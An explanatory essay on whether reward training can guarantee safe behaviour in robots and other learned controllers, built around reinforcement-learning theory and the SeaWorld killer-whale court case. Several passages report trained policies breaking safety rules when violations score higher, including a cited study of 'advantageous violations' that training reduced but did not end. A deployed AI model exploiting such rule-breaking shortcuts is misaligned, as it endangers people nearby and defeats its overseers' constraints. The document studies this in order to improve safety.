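# Whether Behavioural Training Can Assure the Safe Behaviour of Learned Controllers

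## Trained behaviour, guarantees and barriers

Behavioural training means changing what a system does by rewarding the actions its trainers want and penalising or not rewarding the ones they do not want. Animal trainers use this method, and engineers use a mathematical version of it to produce robots, self-driving cars and software agents built on language models. The result is a learned controller, which researchers often call a policy. It is a rule, formed in training rather than written by a programmer, that turns what the system observes into what it does. Because these systems act in the world, sometimes near people, anyone who deploys one needs to know whether its training is enough to support a claim that it will stay within safe limits, or whether it also needs barriers that hold when the trained behaviour fails.

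### How reward training works

A warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station, in aisles where people also walk, and it must not hit them. Several times a second, its controller receives the robot's position, speed and load, and a laser scanner's reading of what is nearby, then issues a command to the wheels. A programmer could write the controller's rule by hand, telling the robot to stop whenever anything comes within two metres. A robot with that rule would rarely hurt anyone, but it would spend much of the day stopped behind parked trolleys. Reward training is attractive because it can find a rule that gets the bins delivered.

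The standard mathematical form is reinforcement learning, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lays out its few terms. The state is the situation as the controller receives it. The action is what the controller does next. The reward is a number that arrives after the action. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

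G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99 per second, a delivery worth 10 points that is thirty seconds away counts for about 7.4. Summing over future rewards matters because the move with the highest immediate reward can be worse in the long run. In Bista's example, a drone that relays a wireless signal gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a dense crowd of users, but when its battery is low it does better to leave and recharge.

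Suppose the warehouse engineers give 10 points for each delivered bin, subtract 1 for each second the delivery takes, and subtract 100 for touching a person. The controller starts out acting almost at random, usually in a simulator. After each batch of runs, an algorithm adds up the rewards and adjusts the numbers inside the controller so that actions followed by high totals become more likely and others less likely. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. Nobody shows the controller the correct action, and training includes no explicit rule against hitting people, only the 100-point penalty for touching one.

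Suppose the robot can save two seconds by taking a blind corner at full speed, and the probability that a person is standing behind it is q. Full speed gains 2 points and loses 100q points on average, so it increases the expected reward whenever q is below 2 per cent. If the engineers raise the penalty to 10,000 points, full speed still increases the expected reward whenever q is below 1 in 5,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never to zero, and it also increases what the robot gains by not moving at all. Bista makes the same point about the drone, whose reward sets quality of service against energy use, collisions and rule violations, saying that the learned policy may break the constraints where the safety penalties are too weak.

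The method also requires the controller to make mistakes, because it must try an unfamiliar action to discover whether it is better or worse than the familiar one. Mistakes are tolerable in a simulator but mostly not in a real warehouse, which is one reason engineers train controllers in simulation before using them in the real world.

### Three strengths of safety claim

Suppose the penalty reduces contacts from forty to two in 10,000 simulated runs. That is a large reduction in risk, but assurance requires a justified claim, backed by evidence and argument, that the system will stay within stated bounds under stated conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes safety mechanisms, which limit risk, from evaluation, which tests a safety claim. According to the survey, such a claim needs clearly defined hazards and evidence that covers the conditions of learning and of use. The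 two contacts were observed in a simulator, so a claim that there will be fewer than one contact in a million runs in a particular building, with particular staff, still has to be justified.

*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), sorts such claims into three levels of strength. It expresses a safety requirement as a function c that is zero or less when the system meets the requirement and positive otherwise. For the warehouse robot, c could be half a metre minus the distance to the nearest person.

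At the weakest level, training only discourages violations. It uses a soft constraint, which loosens the requirement c ≤ 0 to c ≤ ε and penalises any slack ε above zero in the training objective. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that controllers trained this way can be unsafe early on and usually become safer, though nothing formally guarantees it. In return, the method needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, because the controller learns the safety requirement from experience.

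At the middle level, the requirement holds with at least probability p, written Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. Brunke and colleagues state this bound for each moment, not for a whole run. If p is 0.999 per step and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a violation.

A limit on the average is harder to classify. An expected-cost constraint, E[Σc] ≤ d, keeps the average total cost of violations per run at or below a threshold d. Brunke and colleagues put it at the weakest level, next to penalties. So does Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, because the controller remains free to violate the requirement on any given run. But like the probability bound, and unlike a bare penalty, it sets a figure that someone can check. It does not limit how the harm is spread across runs. An average of one unit of harm per run allows ninety-nine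 runs without harm and a hundredth with a hundred units. Much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning concerns optimisation under constraints of this kind.

The strongest claim is a hard constraint, meaning that c ≤ 0 at every step of every run. Reward alone cannot guarantee this. Krasowski and colleagues explain that it requires prior knowledge of the system, in the form of a model that covers everything relevant to safety and allows for more movements than will really occur. For the warehouse, the model might state that people walk no faster than two metres a second, that the scanner detects every one of them and that the brakes always achieve a certain deceleration. An engineer can then prove that the robot stops in time. If someone runs, or the floor is wet, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the warehouse. Brunke and colleagues say that a guarantee can come only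 from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Krasowski and colleagues add that engineers often narrow the claim to exclude collisions that another party makes unavoidable, such as when a person walks into a stationary robot.

Some requirements need stronger claims than others. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as car collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. It accepts soft constraints for preferences, exploration in simulation, and small, recoverable violations, such as briefly exceeding a target speed.

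### Distribution shift and residual risk

All evidence from training and testing comes from some set of situations, and distribution shift is the difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters in use. The warehouse robot may have trained with people who walk upright in orange vests, then encounter someone kneeling to tie a shoelace. New shelving may cause scanner errors. The robot itself can also change, for example if its tyres wear or a replacement camera is mounted a few millimetres off.

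Learned controllers' poor performance outside their training conditions is well documented. Krasowski and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents struggled in states outside their training, and conclude more generally that even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee a safe policy. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a newer class of robot controllers, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. These controllers, which developers often present as generalists, performed markedly worse in surroundings, or with arrangements of objects, that went beyond the training data.

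A monitor that warns of unfamiliar situations helps, but it has limits. Some monitors have a mathematical guarantee on how often they give a warning. Yang and colleagues point out that this guarantee concerns the monitor's own score, assumes that new data resemble the old, and does not by itself prove the system safe under distribution shift. For the largest models, it is unclear what counts as unfamiliar, since their training data include much of the internet.

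Every protective measure, including a fence, leaves some risk, though the amount varies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary entry *residual risk* (2013) defines this as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken". It distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds further ones. For the warehouse robot, the manufacturer might set a speed limit and fit a padded bumper, and the warehouse operator might then mark lanes and instruct staff. In practice, one must ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable and who has the evidence to judge that.

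### The hierarchy of controls

People who manage dangerous workplaces faced a version of this problem long before learned controllers existed, and they ranked the remedies. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five levels, the most effective first. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control*, from the US workplace-safety regulator, gives each a short definition. Applied to the warehouse they look like this:

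| Control | What it does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Pack goods at the shelf, so that nothing has to drive |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard | Use a light, slow robot in place of a heavy, fast one |
| Engineering controls | Isolate people from the hazard | Fence the robot aisles, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens |
| Administrative controls | Change the way people work | Train staff, mark walkways, limit who may enter |
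| Personal protective equipment | Protects the worker's body | Issue steel-capped boots |

The ranking depends on how much each measure relies on people behaving correctly. According to NIOSH, the upper three control exposure without significant human interaction, whereas the lower two require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A fence still works when everyone is tired, but a rule against entering the aisle may not. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need minimal action from the user and prevent the user from tampering with them.

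A 2003 machine-safety standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, ranks inherently safe design above guards because experience shows that even good safeguards can fail, that people bypass them, and that people do not always follow instructions. For example, a robot that is too light and slow to injure anyone remains so even if its fence fails or is removed.

Accident data support the ordering. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* pooled 100 studies of 120 interventions and found engineering controls, together with elimination and substitution, more effective than other approaches, particularly where the protection did not depend on workers choosing to use it. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality and a quarter of moderate quality, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size.

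All of this concerns human workers, so applying it to a learned controller is an analogy. The upper levels of the table rank high because they do not rely on a correct choice at the moment of danger. A trained controller makes such a choice several times a second, so in that respect it resembles the instructed worker more than the fence. There is some case for counting a better controller as safer design and placing it near the top of the table, since it is part of the machine and software does not get bored or skip a step to finish early. However, every robot in a fleet that runs the same software shares the same blind spot, a weakness that human workers lack.

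### Two positions on trained behaviour

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the position that good enough training, together with enough testing, can justify trust in a robot. It argues that safety has to be part of a robot's design from the start, through training data that include failures and rare events, further training aimed at known weaknesses, and continuous evaluation. Its best argument concerns hazards that limits on distance or force cannot prevent. A household robot must not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or mix bleach with ammonia while cleaning, and nobody can write a complete list of such rules. A separate guard able to catch these errors would need about as broad an understanding as the robot it guards, so the robot's own behaviour has to provide much of the safety.

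*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some experimental support for this view. Researchers gave a policy tasks along with the requirements that applied to them, and withdrew reward from runs that broke a requirement. The trained policy committed fewer advantageous violations than the original and completed more legitimate work. However, the training did not eliminate these violations, and the result belongs to the weakest of the three levels.

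The other position is that trained behaviour must be backed by an independent safeguard. This may be a physical barrier, such as a fence or a limit on force; a procedural barrier, which is a rule on access or shutdown that people or other systems enforce from outside; or a safety filter, which is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues lean this way. They think the decision to release a robot should rest on a documented argument about the complete machine as installed, not on a statement that the learned model is safe. If a person might reach into a robot's workspace, the argument must specify the sensor that detects the person, the distance required, the measured time to stop and the individual responsible.

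They also give a practical reason for independence. Engineers need to recheck an independent safeguard mainly when the safeguard changes, or when the conditions it was designed for do. If only trained behaviour controls a hazard, they need to reassess that hazard whenever someone retrains the controller, which happens often for modern systems. Errors can also spread from one component to another. Yang and colleagues recall a driverless taxi in San Francisco whose perception software misread a situation involving a pedestrian. The planning software then pulled the car over, which is ordinarily the cautious thing to do, when it should have stayed still, and the car dragged the pedestrian along the street.

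Neither side holds an absolute view. Sinha and colleagues concede that no training pipeline will cover every situation, and they want guardrails while the robot is running and soft materials that limit the damage when control fails. Defenders of barriers can build them only against hazards they can describe in advance. The two sides still disagree about cases where the harm would be severe and a barrier is possible but would be expensive or reduce speed or usefulness, and where someone proposes relying on a good training and testing record instead.

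## A court's ruling on reward training: the SeaWorld killer whales

In 2014 a US federal appeals court ruled on a similar dispute about trained animals. Trainers at SeaWorld's marine park in Orlando, Florida, performed within reach of killer whales. After a whale killed a trainer in 2010, OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, argued that SeaWorld should have kept its trainers behind a barrier or at a safe distance. SeaWorld answered that it had reduced the danger enough by training the whales with rewards and teaching its staff to read the whales' behaviour.

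Administrative law judge Ken Welsch heard nine days of evidence in 2011 and ruled against SeaWorld in June 2012, in *Secretary of Labor v. Sea World of Florida, LLC*. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that settles disputes over OSHA's citations, declined to review his decision, and SeaWorld appealed. The D.C. Circuit sided with OSHA by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). Welsch's decision gives the fuller account of the training and its failures.

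### How SeaWorld trained whales and people

SeaWorld's trainers began working with killer whales in the 1960s, and injuries were fairly common in the early years. In 1987, during a show at the San Diego park, a leaping whale landed on a trainer who was riding another whale and crushed him between the two animals. SeaWorld's parks stopped all work in the water for six months and eventually adopted a new programme based on operant conditioning, which changes how often an animal does something by changing the consequences.

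Trainers rewarded wanted behaviour with fish, ice, Jell-O, rubdowns or games. When a whale did something unwanted, they ignored it, a neutral response that SeaWorld called the "least reinforcing scenario". They expected unrewarded behaviour to become rarer. The programme only gave or withheld rewards, with no equivalent of the warehouse robot's 100-point penalty.

To make whales safe around swimmers, SeaWorld trained them to ignore people, a process it called desensitisation. A whale first earned rewards for swimming past a trainer who stood beside the pool. The trainer then stood in ankle-deep water, later swam alongside the whale, and finally tried to distract it from the middle of the pool while it had to keep circling the edge. Trainers also taught the whales to leave whatever they were doing and come at a recall signal, either an underwater tone or a slap on the water's surface. Kelly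 Flaherty Clark, who oversaw animal training at Orlando, testified that responding to the slap was probably the whales' most heavily reinforced behaviour.

The staff also went through long training. New staff waited eighteen months to two years before coming within about a metre and a half of a killer whale, and more than three years before making decisions about a whale's behaviour at the poolside. They learned to spot "precursors", signs that a whale might turn aggressive, such as avoiding eye contact, opening the eyes wider, slapping the tail or changing the pace of an approach. From 1988 the parks also wrote and circulated reports on incidents in which a whale behaved unpredictably.

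SeaWorld had separate rules for Tilikum, its largest killer whale at about 6.7 metres and 5.4 tonnes. He was born in the wild and came to SeaWorld from a Canadian park, where he had been involved in a trainer's death. SeaWorld never let trainers swim with him, and only experienced staff worked with him at the poolside. It tried to teach him to leave people in the water alone by raising a pool's floor until he could not swim and rewarding him for moving away, but it never considered him desensitised.

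### Dawn Brancheau's death and the earlier ones

On 24 February 2010 Dawn Brancheau, one of SeaWorld's most senior trainers, was working with the killer whale Tilikum in front of diners at a poolside restaurant. She lay on her back on a ledge a few inches under water, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead, he seized her and pulled her into the pool. A colleague sounded the alarm and played the recall tone, and trainers slapped the water, but Tilikum did not respond. He kept her in the pool for about 45 minutes. SeaWorld's employees testified that he had shown no warning signs and that Brancheau had followed every protocol.

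Tilikum had been present at two earlier deaths. In 1991 a part-time trainer at Sealand of the Pacific in British Columbia slipped and fell into Tilikum's pool. The whales kept her from getting out, and Tilikum repeatedly pushed her under. In 1999 a man hid overnight in the Orlando park, and staff found him dead on Tilikum's back. Nobody saw what happened, and the judge drew no conclusion from that death.

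The death most relevant to the training happened two months before Brancheau's, at Loro Parque in the Canary Islands. SeaWorld's parent company had leased whales to the park and sent staff to set up the same reward programme there. During a training session, one of these whales, Keto, answered a recall tone, then turned back towards the trainer in the water, ignored a recall slap and rammed him in the chest. The trainer died of internal bleeding. SeaWorld's parks suspended work in the water but soon resumed it.

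The recall signals had failed in other emergencies. In 2006 a whale named Kasatka held a San Diego trainer by the foot and dragged him under several times before letting go. In 2004, at the Texas park, a whale named Kyuquot ignored the signals while attacking a trainer during a show. A manager wrote afterwards that, in incidents of this type, "I don't recall any whale responding to any hand slap, food bucket" or other distraction. Whales answered the signals in rehearsals, including some that trainers deliberately made more distracting, but ignored them in all four attacks that the judge examined on this point. SeaWorld could not rehearse the signals during a real attack, so its long record of successful recalls came from situations that lacked the most important condition, a whale attacking a trainer.

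### The four things OSHA had to prove

No specific safety standard covered work with killer whales, so OSHA relied on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. A violation of the clause has four elements.

| What OSHA had to prove | SeaWorld's position | The judge's finding |
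|---|---|---|
| An activity at work presented a hazard | Injury was improbable if trainers followed the protocols; not contested on appeal | Yes: Brancheau's death was sufficient evidence |
| The employer or its industry recognised the hazard | The training controlled the risk, so no recognised hazard remained | Yes: manuals, incident reports and managers' comments showed it |
| The hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm | Not contested on appeal | Yes: Brancheau's death was sufficient evidence |
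| A feasible measure could eliminate or materially reduce the hazard | The existing training was already an adequate measure | Yes: barriers and distance, which SeaWorld had since adopted |

SeaWorld's own precautions counted as evidence that it recognised the hazard. In a talk about Tilikum, it warned new staff at the killer whale stadium that anyone who ended up in the water with him might not survive. Managers had made similar comments on incident reports for years, and one wrote in 2002 that "our whales should never be viewed as routine, nor predictable". SeaWorld objected that the judge was using its safety programme as proof of a hazard without first requiring OSHA to prove the programme inadequate. It cited a case about postal workers in which OSHA had not shown that anyone was hit by a car because the employer's reflective clothing was too dim. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison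 because whales had injured and killed people while SeaWorld's programme was in use.

SeaWorld also compared its whales to violent tenants in an apartment block, whose behaviour a landlord cannot predict. The judge pointed out that this contradicted SeaWorld's claim that operant conditioning made the whales predictable. SeaWorld also decided when and on what terms trainers met the whales, which a landlord cannot do with tenants.

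### The predictability figure

Chuck Tompkins, who oversaw animal training across the SeaWorld parks, testified that the company could predict its whales' behaviour more than 98 per cent of the time. He multiplied an average of 20 whales by 10 sessions a day, 365 days a year, for the 22 years from 1988 to 2009, which gives about 1.6 million sessions. He then compared twelve reported injuries with that total.

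Twelve injuries in 1.6 million sessions is about one in 134,000, whereas 98 per cent reliability would allow some 32,000 sessions to go wrong. The calculation includes no explanation of the difference. Even at the lower injury rate, 73,000 sessions a year would produce one injury roughly every 22 months.

The judge gave the figure no weight, mainly because the count of 1.6 million sessions did not measure exposure to danger. Moving a whale to a back pool and performing a twenty-minute show each counted as a session. Tompkins did not separate work in the water from work beside it, or touching a whale from standing nearby. Closing a gate carries a different risk from spending ten minutes in the water, so including thousands of gate closings lowers the apparent injury rate without making time in the water any safer.

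The count of failures was also incomplete. It left out close calls and occasions when a whale ignored its training, though these bear more directly on predictability than injuries do. Staff reported their own incidents without written rules on when to do so, and Tompkins admitted that the parks had missed some. His count of twelve also excluded serious injuries to a Loro Parque trainer in 2007, the death there in 2009 and Brancheau's death. The judge could not calculate a corrected rate from the record, because nobody had surveyed what the trainers and whales did each day.

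### Why the record never counted against the training

SeaWorld's method of investigating incidents had a more basic flaw. Its standard report form asked whether the employee's actions had contributed to the accident. In 1998 a reviewer at the California park complained that the question was pointless because the trainers conditioned every aspect of the whales' behaviour, so the answer was always yes. The judge called this a closed system. If training makes a whale predictable and every attack has a precursor, then any attack means that someone missed the precursor or responded badly, and no number of attacks can show that the training itself is unreliable.

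The system also put pressure on the trainers, who were supposed to act as a safeguard. In 1999 trainers in San Diego ended a show early after Kasatka ignored signals and tried to grab a man's hands and feet. A senior manager criticised them and reminded staff to use every available resource before cancelling a show. In 2006 Kasatka dragged the same man underwater by the foot.

Jeffrey Andrews, a former SeaWorld trainer who testified for the company as an expert, thought that Tilikum had been curious about the unfamiliar feel of Brancheau's long hair, and that her mistake was letting it float within his reach. If he was right, Tilikum had met something his training did not cover, and a rule about hair might be the remedy. However, Andrews had not spoken to the eyewitnesses, one of whom said that Tilikum took Brancheau by the arm. Flaherty Clark, SeaWorld's head of training, testified that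 Tilikum had seen ponytails close up every day for 19 years and never reacted. The judge accepted her evidence and rejected Andrews's theory as speculation. Flaherty Clark's evidence was in a way worse for SeaWorld, because it meant that the attack happened in a situation the whale knew well.

OSHA's expert, David Duffus, studied killer whales in the wild and had never trained one. He wrote that Tilikum's behaviour resembled what he had seen in about a hundred hunts. But killer whales are not known to prey on people in the wild, and Duffus admitted that he did not know whether captivity changes their behaviour. The judge did not need to settle Tilikum's motive, because a whale that seizes someone out of curiosity can kill them just as easily. Duffus accepted that the company's training works, but said that "it does not work all the time."

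The judge agreed. He described the programme as detailed and intensive, but the legal test was whether it had significantly reduced the danger. Two whales trained under it had each killed a trainer, two months apart, so he concluded that the programme had not done so. As a statistical argument, this is open to challenge, because two deaths close together are weak evidence of the long-run rate, and the earlier injuries suggest that the programme did improve on what came before. His reasoning is stronger as a judgment that a danger of death remained, which the company could remove by other means.

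By law, the appeal court had to accept the judge's factual findings if a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence, and it held that a reasonable person could have. The ruling is therefore good authority that a reward-training record can fail to justify close contact, but it is not an independent scientific finding about how reliable the training was.

### The barrier, the fine and the California warning

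OSHA proposed physical barriers, a minimum distance or other measures that gave equal protection, such as pool floors that rise to stop a whale swimming. Duffus testified that Tilikum could lunge some way out of the pool but could not reach a person standing 1.5 to 2.4 metres back on dry land. Unlike a recall signal, distance protects the trainer whether or not the whale cooperates, because the whale's anatomy limits its reach. Such measures therefore rank above training in the hierarchy of controls.

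Feasibility was easier to decide because SeaWorld had already made the change. After Brancheau's death it stopped performances in the water with all its whales, kept trainers about three metres from Tilikum or behind a clear plastic screen, and returned him to the shows. The D.C. Circuit defined a feasible measure as one that is economically and technologically possible. SeaWorld did not argue that barriers were technically impossible or that they had hurt its profits, and the court noted that SeaWorld did not deny they would materially reduce the danger.

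OSHA had asked for a fine of $70,000 for a wilful violation, meaning that the employer knowingly disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety. The judge found neither, and called SeaWorld a safety-conscious employer that constantly refined its training. He reclassified the violation as serious and set the fine at $7,000. He also limited his order to performances, because veterinary care and cleaning require some contact and SeaWorld had a duty to look after its animals.

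SeaWorld argued that it had no fair warning that the law required barriers, because California's workplace-safety agency had investigated Kasatka's 2006 attack and issued no citation. The judges rejected this, partly because the investigation was by a state agency and concerned a different park. The agency's memorandum of February 2007, written three years before Brancheau died, also undermined the argument. In it, the agency described SeaWorld as a recognised leader in training killer whales and found that staff had followed their emergency procedures, but concluded that, short of ending all contact in the water, "there is no guarantee" of keeping employees safe.

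### Judge Kavanaugh's dissent

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the appeal court and now on the Supreme Court, asked who had the authority to decide whether the show was too dangerous. He took no position on the danger itself and did not defend SeaWorld's training or its statistics. He wrote that football players, bull riders and stunt performers willingly accept serious risks, sometimes because of the danger. He thought Congress, the states and the courts that hear injury claims could limit such activities, but that Congress had never given that power to the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, through a general clause about workplace hazards.

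Kavanaugh's best argument was that a barrier changes the show SeaWorld sells. A logging company can adopt safer methods and still sell the same timber, but in sport and entertainment, he wrote, "the product is the production", so the audience pays to see the risky activity itself. The department accepted that it could not ban tackling in professional football, because contact is intrinsic to the game. Kavanaugh saw no principled reason why close contact with whales was less intrinsic to SeaWorld's show, and he quoted a judge in a related case who had described that contact as the basis of SeaWorld's business model.

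The majority replied that Congress had made employers responsible for safety, so a worker's willingness to take a risk does not cancel that duty. They thought Kavanaugh's approach could equally shield employers in construction, logging and firefighting. They argued that close contact was not essential to the shows, since SeaWorld had continued them without it and had told the court that the company did not depend on the public seeing its trainers in danger. They declined to settle the comparison with football because SeaWorld had not raised it before the Commission. That left Kavanaugh's question about where to draw the line largely unanswered.

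Jerry Laws, the editor of a workplace-safety magazine, called the dissent "simply absurd" in *The SeaWorld Case* (2014). OSHA, however, later moved towards Kavanaugh's view. In the Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), it proposed to stop applying the clause to risks integral to a professional activity if the employer has made reasonable efforts to control them and could not eliminate them without fundamentally altering the activity. It listed animal handling and performance among the fields that might qualify. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* (2025) criticised the proposal as an attempt to reverse the SeaWorld outcome. According to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the rule was still a proposal in July 2026, with public hearings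 due to begin on 19 August.

If OSHA adopts the rule, it might not protect an employer in exactly SeaWorld's position, because the court found that barriers left the essence of the show intact. The proposal concerns the limits of OSHA's power and does not dispute the judge's findings about the whales.

### What carries over to machines

Most of the differences between a killer whale and a learned controller make the controller's safety easier to assure. Nobody designed Tilikum's strength, appetites or hunting behaviour, which he had before his training began. Engineers choose what a robot can sense, how fast it can move and how hard it can push. They can also copy a controller and run it through thousands of simulated emergencies without endangering anyone. SeaWorld had only a handful of animals, each with its own history, and could not stage a real attack to test the recall signal.

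A whale's behaviour also keeps changing. In 2009 a SeaWorld manager noted that the males grew less consistent as they approached adolescence. Engineers can freeze a controller so that the version in use is the one that passed the tests, until someone retrains it. They can also record what the controller received and commanded, then replay an accident with one detail changed, whereas SeaWorld had to reconstruct attacks from video and memory. With good logs, a robot's developer could correct most of the faults in Tompkins's calculation by counting only the hours spent near people, recording every near miss and including every failure.

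Better records would not solve every problem. SeaWorld's emergency signal depended on the same trained obedience that had just failed. A robot that has learned to stop on command has the same weakness, but a switch that cuts power to its motors does not rely on the learned controller. Trainers could intervene early only if the whale gave some sign, and a controller may give none. The warehouse robot that learned to take a blind corner at full speed will do the same on the day someone is standing there.

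As in the *Shortcuts and Boundaries* experiment, training at SeaWorld seems to have made failures rarer but not ended them, and both Duffus and the appeal judges accepted that the programme often worked. SeaWorld lost because the remaining failures could kill and it could prevent them at little apparent cost. The same reasoning applies to a robot that can do its job behind a fence. It helps less with a robot that has to lift a patient out of bed. That job is closer to the veterinary work that the judge left out of his order because it could not be done entirely from a distance.

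## What reward and penalty training can promise in theory

SeaWorld's trainers could only give or withhold rewards, but engineers can also subtract points for a violation and calculate how large the penalty must be for the safe behaviour to score highest. The theoretical results are more encouraging than SeaWorld's record, but they mostly apply to an ideal controller, one that has found the highest-scoring behaviour in a world that matches the designer's description.

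### How large the penalty has to be

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* derives the threshold for tasks in which breaking a rule pays. Take one task and sort every run the controller could make into runs that keep the rules and runs that break them. Let V_c be the best score among the compliant runs and V_v the best score among the violating ones. Now subtract a fixed penalty λ from every run that breaks a rule. The compliant scores stay the same and the best violating score drops to V_v − λ, so the best compliant run scores highest exactly when

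λ > V_v − V_c

Suppose the warehouse robot can score 0.9 by cutting through a staff-only area and 0.6 by going round it. With a penalty of 0.2, the shortcut still scores higher, at 0.7. At 0.3 the two routes tie, and at 0.4 the shortcut scores 0.5, so going round becomes the best behaviour. The penalty only has to exceed the shortcut's original advantage of 0.3, so a shortcut that could kill someone needs no larger penalty than a harmless one with the same advantage.

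The designer therefore has to know the gap in every situation the robot will meet. If pallets block part of the long route one day and going round scores only 0.2, the gap grows to 0.7. The penalty of 0.4 that worked the day before is then too small, because the shortcut still scores 0.5 after the penalty. Working out the gap means knowing the best violating run, which may be a form of cheating that nobody has thought of. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* proves that a gap exists by executing a violating run that scores more than any compliant run could. This gives a minimum size for the gap, but the designer needs the maximum to choose a penalty.

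If every run scores between 0 and 1 before penalties, a penalty above 1 exceeds any possible gap in score, but this works only if the shortcut is certain to incur the penalty. If a shortcut that gains 0.3 points leads to a violation only with probability q, the penalty has to exceed 0.3/q, which is 300,000 points for a one-in-a-million risk. As at the blind corner, no finite penalty covers every case. The designer could instead penalise the risky act itself, such as entering the corner at speed, which makes the deduction certain again but requires a list of risky acts.

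### Penalties that arrive late

Harm often comes some time after the mistake that caused it. A loaded robot that is going too fast for its brakes has not hit anyone yet, but no command can now prevent the collision. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, analysed this case for deterministic systems, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They used the largest possible safe set, meaning all the states from which the system can still avoid failure forever. They proved that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal controller stays inside this set, and that any larger penalty works too. For a system that acts in discrete steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

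p* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here T is the longest possible time between leaving the safe set and failing. R_out is the highest reward per step outside the set, R_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not end inside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe behaviour across all starting points in the set. The bracket is a cautious estimate of the gap V_v − V_c, because it compares the most reward the controller could get outside the set with the least it could get inside.

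Dividing by γ^T accounts for the delay, because training discounts later penalties as well as later rewards. If fifty steps separate the mistake from the crash, the division makes the required penalty about 1.7 times larger when γ is 0.99 per step, and about 194 times larger when γ is 0.9. Even a very large penalty may therefore not stop a controller trained with a short horizon from making the mistake.

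Massiani and colleagues concede that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because they rarely know the safe set accurately. An enormous penalty would suffice in theory, but in practice very large penalties can make the controller explore poorly and the calculations unstable, so it is better to find one that is just large enough. The proof also assumes an upper limit on the time to failure and leaves out errors from learning. Still, it helps explain why penalties often work better than their reputation suggests. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods found controllers that met the constraints and outperformed a purpose-built constrained algorithm.

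*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case limit, proves that if some policy can meet the limit, the optimal policy has zero probability of violating it as the penalty grows without bound. If no policy can meet the limit, they all incur the penalty, so it no longer favours the safer ones. For example, no policy can guarantee that the warehouse robot is never within half a metre of a person, because people can walk up to it.

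### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

A designer who cannot work out the right penalty can state how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable and have the algorithm search for the price. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The word "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The constrained version adds a cost c, for example 1 for each contact with a person, and a threshold d:

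maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

The cost determines which policies are feasible, and the reward ranks the feasible ones (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

The standard way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as an adjustable price per unit of cost. It folds the constraint into a single objective:

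L = E[Σ r] − λ (E[Σ c] − d)

Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and average cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above d, and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost was under d.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 contacts per run and the penalty λ starts at 20 points per contact. A batch of 10,000 runs produces 300 contacts, an average of 0.03. If the algorithm changes λ by 500 times the excess, λ rises by 500 × 0.02 = 10, to 30. A later batch has 60 contacts, or 0.006 per run, and λ falls by 2. The designer doesn't need to know how much reward any shortcut would gain. But the algorithm uses the same λ in all situations and sets it by the overall average, so a controller can meet the limit by being very careful in quiet aisles, where care takes little extra time, and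 careless at the busy crossing, where a shortcut saves the most time.

Even the best fixed penalty can fail to single out the policy the designer wants. In a small example from Massiani and colleagues, a controller chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward but leads to failure. The limit on risk lets it take the risky action 10 per cent of the time. If it takes that action with probability θ and the penalty is p, its expected score is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). When p is below 10, the score is highest if the controller always takes the risk, and when p is above 10, it is highest if the controller never does. When p is exactly 10, the score is zero whatever θ is, so always taking the risk scores the same as taking it the permitted 10 per cent of the time.

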